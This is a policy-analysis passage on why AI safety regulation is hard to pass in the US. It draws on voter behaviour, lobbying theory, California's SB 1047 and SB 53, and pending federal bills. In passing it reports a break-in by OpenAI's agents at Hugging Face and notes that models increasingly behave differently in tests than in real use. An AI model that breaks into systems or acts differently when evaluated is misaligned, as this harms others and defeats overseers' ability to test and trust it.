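When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. On average, the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimate was slightly negative.

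Healy and Malhotra then estimated the benefit that voters were ignoring. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending cost $6.7 million, so each additional dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in that cycle. Flood defences last longer than one presidential term, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings. After allowing for interest and wear, they estimated the total benefit at about $15 per dollar spent.

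The $7.37 estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about $1.60 to $13, based on the study's standard error. It is also an average, and the next dollar would probably achieve less, because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even the low end exceeds the dollar spent, and the government was spending very little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, it averaged $195 million a year, about one-sixteenth of the $3.05 billion it spent on relief.

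### Why voters ignored preparedness

Healy and Malhotra found that spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect on votes as spending over all three years. If voters cared only about the recent past, the final year's spending should have had a larger effect. Voters also didn't reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which should be easier to credit to the right president, and they ignored even the largest projects. These tests can't entirely rule out short terms or confusion about credit as reasons voters don't reward prevention, since a flood wall finished within one term may not face a flood until ten years later.

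Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending served shared purposes, and the 0.4% that went to individuals was too little to tell whether voters would reward it. The study didn't directly test the preparedness paradox, so we can't tell whether voters fail to imagine the disasters that were prevented or just like receiving payments. Either explanation suggests that voters would give politicians little credit for AI safety testing, which gives everyone a little protection but no payment.

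Voters sometimes support prevention, usually after a disaster has shown them the danger. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood defences with 64% of the vote. But this concern may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding the city, but by mid-2008 only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole fall.

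Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, is a more hopeful example. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and officials into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9% more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the communities may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, politicians can earn some credit for prevention by letting people take part in it.

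Evidence from other countries supports the finding about relief. After the Elbe flooded eastern Germany in August 2002, the governing Social Democrats gained about seven percentage points in the flooded areas. About a quarter of the gain remained at the 2005 election and none at the next. In India, voters punished governing parties for bad rains, but less when the government had responded vigorously. They seemed to consider only the last year before an election, which suggests that short memories may matter more than they appeared to in the American data.

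*Learning about Voter Rationality* argues that even rational voters may change their votes after an event that no politician controls, because the event gives them new information about their leaders. A flood, for example, shows voters how well a president copes. By the same reasoning, voters learn almost nothing about their leaders from a flood wall that no flood has reached. Informing voters better would not fully solve this problem, because the evidence they need doesn't exist until something goes wrong.

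### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Preventing harm could be more popular for AI than for floods, because taxpayers pay for flood defences, while a few companies that most Americans distrust would be the first to pay for AI safety tests. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI systems. In the same poll, 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

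"Guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a halt in training, so the 91% probably want very different things. People can also favour a rule without voting for the candidate who proposes it.

Far fewer voters choose AI when pollsters ask them for a single priority. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October 2026, voters could name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, compared with 22% for the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% chose AI as "the most important problem facing the US today". After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres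 a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

These results are compatible because a voter can call several things a major factor but only one the most important. For example, someone who voted mainly on the cost of living and blamed data centres for a higher electricity bill could be in NBC's 56% but not in Buchanan's 1%.

Many of the 56% may also have been thinking of data centres rather than dangerous models. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts report that 65% of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August 2026 opposed building data centres in their own communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, especially water, and 15% mentioned their quality of life, including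 noise.

Opposing a data centre requires much less foresight than preventing a biological attack. People can see the data centre from their homes and may blame it for their bills. Voters find it easiest to punish politicians for harms like this, which are already happening and have an obvious culprit.

### The November 2026 midterms

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes.

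The restrictions on data centres could slow AI development by accident. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). But a building ban applies equally to data centres that stream films and those that train dangerous models, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model before release.

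AI was also an issue in campaigns for higher office. Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races, according to an analysis in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). The party's House campaign committee focused on attacking Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. A few campaigns went further. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

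Groups for and against regulation spent heavily through super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums for election campaigns but can't give the money to candidates. The main industry group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry side's aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the quarter before the election, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By Gage's count, industry groups had spent $27.9 million as of 6 November, and groups that favour regulation had spent $44.4 million.

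| Group | Who was behind it | How its candidates or targets fared |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | It lost all three competitive races it entered and won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm, and some Anthropic staff | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
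| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaigners, including a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

The AI super PAC Leading the Future made its biggest general-election bet on Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It spent $3.2 million supporting Graham according to official records, and $4.8 million according to press reports. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements about "Data Center Darline" and won.

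Party probably explains most of the apparent success of the groups that favour regulation. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. The 11 victories of Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance involved only ten candidates, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted, and nine of the ten were Republicans. Public First is the best evidence because it supported candidates of both parties. If its money or its cause had decided these races, the Republicans it supported should have done better.

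Victories in safe seats are just as uninformative, because a group can back enough certain winners to report a high success rate without changing any result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million, and that most of the money they spent in competitive races backed losers.

### Why analysts disagree about AI's effect on the vote

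Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues from the exit poll and the local ballot measures that data centres did decide votes. The Massachusetts researchers argue more cautiously that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had records that favoured the AI industry. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans who won had similar records. Republicans in Congress favoured data centres on average, so one would expect most of the losers to have favoured them too.

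Reason acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its suggested explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little advantage. Candidates in difficult seats may also have been more willing to try the message. The raw comparison can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that the advertisements didn't work.

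Hashim doubts that AI decided people's votes, apart from certain local races and ballot measures. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small group of committed voters can still matter. If 1% of voters switched from one party to the other because of AI, the gap between the parties would change by two percentage points, which could decide a close race but couldn't produce a landslide. Many voters who put AI first would have voted for the same party anyway, so the real effect was probably smaller.

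The disagreement is partly about what it means for an issue to matter. Hardly anyone thinks that AI alone won the election for the Democrats. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think that AI fed worries about the economy, corruption and wealthy interests, which did influence votes. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, similarly said that voters felt they were losing control of a world that was changing too fast, rather than anger about one specific thing AI had done.

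### How much voters stand in the way

The midterms suggest that supporting AI regulation is not dangerous for a politician. Voters are therefore a weaker obstacle to early action on AI than to early action on floods. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry money less than before, which makes strong legislation more likely. The midterms did not show whether voters reward prevention, as Healy and Malhotra tested, because no candidate had prevented an AI disaster.

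Voters don't push very hard for politicians to prevent harm from AI. A representative who ignores biological weapons will lose almost no votes, while one who stops a data centre has a result that voters can see. Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge the Democrats by whether AI policy has affected their daily lives. By that standard, the party would get credit for lower electricity bills but not for a testing law that prevented harm without anyone noticing. A party that wants to be re-elected might therefore spend most of its effort on the harms that people already see.

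More demanding measures might also be less popular. Large AI companies can absorb the cost of a few weeks of tests, but a long slowdown could threaten voters' jobs and reduce the value of their pensions and shares. Technology shares fell after the midterms just because investors feared that data centres would be built more slowly. Voters who want guardrails may not accept losing retirement savings for them, especially if the danger then fails to appear.

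## Who pays for prevention, and how they resist it

Most voters would gain a little from safety rules and rarely think about them. A few companies would pay most of the cost, so they have good reason to track every clause of a bill.

### Why five firms can outweigh a whole country

Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI firms $1 billion and save each of 340 million Americans $50. The firms would lose $5 billion and the public would gain $17 billion. The firms may still defeat the rule, even though it would leave the country $12 billion better off.

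If a firm spends $30 million on lobbying and raises the chance of defeating a rule by 10 percentage points, it gains $100 million on average. A citizen who writes to a senator to support the rule has far less to gain, because even if the letter had one chance in 10,000 of saving it, the letter would be worth half a cent to the citizen.

If every American contributed a dollar, they would raise $340 million, more than twice what the five firms would spend at $30 million each. But each person would get the $50 whether or not they contributed, so each does better by keeping the dollar. The economist Mancur Olson set out this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each firm is also tempted to let the others pay, but much less so, because it would profit even if it paid for all the lobbying itself.

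With AI, the $50 saving would probably be an average, as when prevention removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost each person $5,000. The firms would pay every time, but in 99 cases out of 100 the citizen would never notice any saving.

Olson's argument explains a lot, but on its own it predicts that the United States would have almost no rules on car safety or air pollution. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson explained why such rules exist anyway by sorting policies according to who pays and who gains. The AI examples in this table illustrate Wilson's four types.

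| | A few people gain | Many people gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: publishers want AI developers to pay for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: developers must test models before release |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics: data centre owners get tax breaks | Majoritarian politics: a long slowdown makes everyone safer but reduces growth |

Wilson called rules like safety tests "entrepreneurial" because they usually pass only when somebody takes up the cause of people who haven't organised, often helped by a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety with a book published in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed a federal car safety law that same year.

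AI campaigners gained similar material in the summer of 2026, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. On 16 September a coalition cited these incidents and whistleblowers' accounts in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

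The companies are also less united than the five firms in the example. A developer that already pays for thorough tests loses little from a law requiring them, and gains if its rivals have to pay too. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation and endorsed the idea of independent monitors inside them. He argued that only legislation could require monitors at every company.

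### When growth and pensions depend on AI

A government may regulate AI companies lightly even if they never lobby it. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that elected governments depend on private firms to invest and hire, and lose office when the economy does badly. If a new rule makes firms invest less, the economy and the government both suffer, even if no firm has made a threat. Officials who foresee this may drop the rule.

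The American economy relied heavily on AI investment by 2025. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman cautioned that growth would probably have fallen by less than that without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference. Much of the equipment also came from abroad, which reduces its net contribution to GDP. Even so, a president who halted that investment would have risked a very weak economy.

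Savers also have money at stake in AI. In late 2025 seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A worker with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the index therefore had about $33,000 in those seven. If their shares fell by 20%, the worker would lose about $6,600, far more than the $50 the safety rule in the example would save.

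Some local governments already budget for revenue from data centres. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, and the state legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that data centres supplied as much as 31% of local revenue in areas where the industry was well established. A county that already pays teachers with this money has more to lose than one that has only been promised it. This may be one reason why so many communities without such revenue voted against data centres in November 2026.

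The industry also argues that state AI laws would reduce federal revenue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding these laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Even if the estimate is right, the gain would be roughly 1% of federal revenue over the period. Most of it would also have little to do with safety tests at a few large developers, because those tests hardly affect how fast a hospital or an insurer adopts AI.

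Economic dependence on AI changes the politics that Wilson described. If a rule lowers growth and share prices, many people pay for it, so the politics become majoritarian, and a politician may oppose the rule in good faith on behalf of constituents. A few weeks of testing before a launch should barely affect investment, whereas a cap on computing power would directly reduce orders for chips and buildings. Dependence therefore gives governments a strong reason to avoid slowing AI development but only a weak one to avoid requiring tests. It can also give them a reason to favour prevention, because a serious AI accident might frighten investors more than any rule.

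### What California kept and what it dropped

California's legislature has passed two major bills on frontier AI in two years, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Comparing them shows which preventive duties could get past the industry and the governor.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
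|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one before training and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Required before use or release | Large developers publish a summary when they release a model |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
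| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, 30% after that | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure duties but dropped every duty that could have stopped a release. Many large developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily. The penalties are also much smaller. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first violation could have cost $100 million under SB 1047, though only if it caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53 it costs at most $1 million.

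Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. So did some people with no obvious financial stake, including several California Democrats in Congress, who worried about its effects on research and open-weight models. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Anthropic said after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, and the other large developers resisted it much less than they had SB 1047.

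In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 uses the same threshold of computing power, 10^26 operations, so that objection can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. It still has some force, because a badly chosen threshold does less damage in a law about disclosure than in one that can block a product. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended starting with transparency, partly because evidence about the risks was still developing.

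California's economic dependence on the AI industry probably played a part in the veto. In the same message, the governor pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* says the veto was widely seen as a way to protect OpenAI. The article is reporting a suspicion, and a wish to protect OpenAI can't be distinguished from a governor's ordinary wish to keep a successful industry.

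Beyond California, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus in the United States and abroad on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

Companies that disliked state laws could oppose them one at a time, but a single federal law on the same subject could override or block them all. This is called pre-emption, and it became the main fight over AI in Congress.

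In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most AI laws, without putting federal safety rules in their place. The House passed the bill by one vote. Supporters of the clause, led in the Senate by Ted Cruz, argued that 50 sets of rules would hold back American companies and help China.

In Wilson's scheme the ban was client politics, because a few companies would gain and the burden would fall on a public that was hardly paying attention. The companies could therefore be expected to win, but the ban would also have taken power from state officials, who were well organised and knew exactly what they would lose. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee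 law against copying their voices. Each group had a concentrated interest of its own, and most were not thinking about catastrophic risk.

Cruz tried to save the ban by making it a condition for federal broadband money, and negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and moved to delete the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025. The margin was larger than the real opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted with the majority once they knew they had lost.

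Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block the state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating language they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The final bill contained rules on military and intelligence uses of AI but did not override the state laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

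### Pressure without a statute

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain funds left over from a federal broadband programme.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each step since. Its director, Alan Butler, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already forbids it. Opposition again crossed party lines, with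 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposing an AI bill of rights for citizens at about the time of the order.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would support the administration's legal case. Under its theory, a state law such as Colorado's AI Act is void wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, even if Congress never mentioned it. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. As of late November no court had ruled on the theory.

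Lawsuits can help weaken a law even before a court rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The suits may not fully explain the change, since Polis had voiced doubts when signing the original law and legislators had already postponed it once.

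Other states went ahead. Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. CCIA opposed it in a committee hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

### From an override to a federal minimum

On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The politics changed the next month, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) observes that administration officials had spent months dismissing AI's security risks and dealing with safety mainly by trying to pre-empt state laws, and then changed their tone remarkably.

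Supporters of pre-emption now had to offer something in return. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and states would lose some of their powers for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That was much narrower than the 2025 ban, but such laws are central to preventing harm. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

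Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists opposition to the draft bill from industry, civil society and labour groups. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", in a Roll Call story republished by ArcaMax. Bullock judged the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the override.

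*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of the 269-page draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in seven weeks, and how the bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. The July version barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It did not affect general laws, protections for children or rules for people who use AI.

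Senators were meanwhile discussing a bigger trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate two days later rejected that kind of exchange and asked Congress for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed.

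That position has since spread. On 19 November, after the Democrats' midterm victory, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which federal rules override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their own outline the same day. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the outline "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, stresses that Utah could keep its own safeguards. Defending states' powers gives conservatives who distrust federal regulation a reason to support AI rules.

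As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state AI laws, and the executive order's effect still depends on the courts. A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would also leave room for dispute. For example, if federal law required a brief report within three days and a state required a full one within 15 days, someone would have to decide which was more protective.

### The industry's case for one set of rules

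CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. A company that sells across the country has to check whether each of the 131 applies to it, even if most concern other matters. State laws also raise a democratic objection, because developers usually release one model for the whole country. A strict rule in California can therefore decide what people in Texas get to use, although Texans never voted on it. Some legislators share lobbyists' concern about differing state laws. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

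This case is stronger for laws on everyday uses of AI than for laws on frontier safety. Only a few states regulate frontier developers, and most of the duties they impose don't conflict. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines, though dealing with two agencies and two definitions of an incident still costs money. A single federal standard would remove that duplication even if it were strict, which is a good reason to judge pre-emption proposals by the duties they put in place of the state laws.

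Small firms have better grounds for complaint, because compliance is largely a fixed cost. Astral Codex Ten guessed that such tests would cost $25 million, which is trivial for the largest developers but a quarter of a $100 million training budget.

The usual solution is to exempt smaller companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. It adds further tiers based on how much a developer spends on AI (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). These exemptions answer most of the complaint, but they weaken prevention, since a small developer could build something dangerous too, as Newsom argued about SB 1047. The compute threshold has to rise as training becomes cheaper, or it will eventually cover ordinary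 firms.

Critics also object that safety rules protect established companies. In 2023, according to CSIS, OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models. Many smaller developers suspected that it wanted to keep them out of the market. An established company can afford lawyers and already knows officials, while a newcomer may run out of money waiting for a licensing decision.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is some evidence that this can happen. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, compares websites' use of outside technology suppliers before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Websites cut their use of these suppliers by about 15%, and the market became about 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. The GDPR applied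 to firms of every size, so a law that exempts small developers should concentrate the market less.

The objection is strongest against licensing and weakest against tests that only the largest developers must pass. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had little reason to fight SB 1047 if strict rules mainly benefited incumbents. More plausibly, large companies want rules they can easily meet and oppose rules that could stop their releases.

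The reaction to Anthropic's proposed legislation shows how hard it is to tell these motives apart. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Hashim attributed the bill's weakness to business interests. But six weeks later Amodei publicly asked for pacing and a speed limit on self-improving AI, neither of which a company would want if it cared only about this year's sales. Anthropic may have thought the earlier draft was the most Congress would accept.

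### What the federal bills would require before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the model | What the developer needs before release |
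|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised version) | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation, but no binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval for each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside the company | A model that meets safety standards set by the government |

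The MONITOR Act would introduce full licensing. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development, requiring evaluators to test models before the company used them internally. This matters because OpenAI's agents caused their damage without a public release. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect allow it to ban AI research carried out entirely by AI. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

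All three bills would therefore require outsiders to test the model and let a public authority stop it, provisions that California dropped in 2025. In 2024 a Democratic governor vetoed a weaker version of these. The companies have at least as much money and ability to lobby as they did then, so Olson's argument can't explain the change. Wilson's account of scandals and political entrepreneurs fits much better.

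These bills may not pass, however. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers by mid-September. That month Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that the full House had not voted on any of the 11 that House committees had approved. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

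Industry also gets a second chance to resist a law between its passage and its start date. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start 18 months after the president signed it. If that happened in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. Colorado's law had a similar delay. Polis signed it in May 2024 with a start date of February 2026. Legislators then postponed it to June 2026 and replaced it in May 2026, before anyone had to comply with the original.

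## What is lost by waiting for proof of harm

The SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it is signed, which would give companies time to prepare and the regulator time to hire staff, but the technology could change in the meantime. Many legislators would rather wait even longer, until they have evidence of serious harm, and this wish is often sincere. Waiting makes sense if the evidence arrives while a government can still act on it, but it may arrive too late.

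### The dilemma of control and the dilemma of evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). For example, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust in the early 1950s, but by then the city had grown up around the car, and most new American cars had no catalytic converter until 1975.

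In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson (2016) argues that the dilemma is real but not absolute. Experts could not calculate the chance of a nuclear meltdown with any confidence, yet governments controlled reactors strictly, because there were few reactors, trained organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. In the 1970s biologists paused their first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson admits the biologists may just have been lucky.

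Parson expects more trouble from technologies with many uses and vague boundaries, and lists AI among them. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre, so a government can find the developers about as easily as it can find nuclear plants. Running a finished model takes far less hardware. Once the weights are public, controlling the model's users is more like controlling hobbyists who use the $200 home gene-editing kits that Parson mentions. Frontier AI can therefore go suddenly from easy to hard to control, when somebody publishes or steals the weights.

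The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. Some evidence arrives slowly for scientific reasons. For example, models increasingly behave differently in tests than in real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. Developers already have other evidence but keep it private for commercial reasons.

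A law can't speed up science much, but it can require disclosure, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that policymakers set up reporting by frontier developers. SB 53's disclosure duties are therefore more valuable than they seem when compared with the powers California dropped, though developers can disclose only what their tests have found.

### How a race shortens the time to act

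Both dilemmas are milder when a technology spreads slowly. Competition leaves developers less time to look for problems before release, so the first signs of harm appear later. It also makes rivals copy each other faster, so wide use comes sooner. Dangerous abilities are often valuable too. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws, it warned defenders but also showed competitors that such a model was possible.

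Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months, which gives a rough idea of how much time there is to act. Suppose a laboratory discovers a dangerous ability in its newest model on the day the president signs a law with an 18-month delay. If the lag stays the same, anyone could download a model with that ability 14 months before the law took effect. The lag may be closer to six months for cyber capabilities, but the model would still be available a year before the law took effect. Congress would also have needed time to write the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years.

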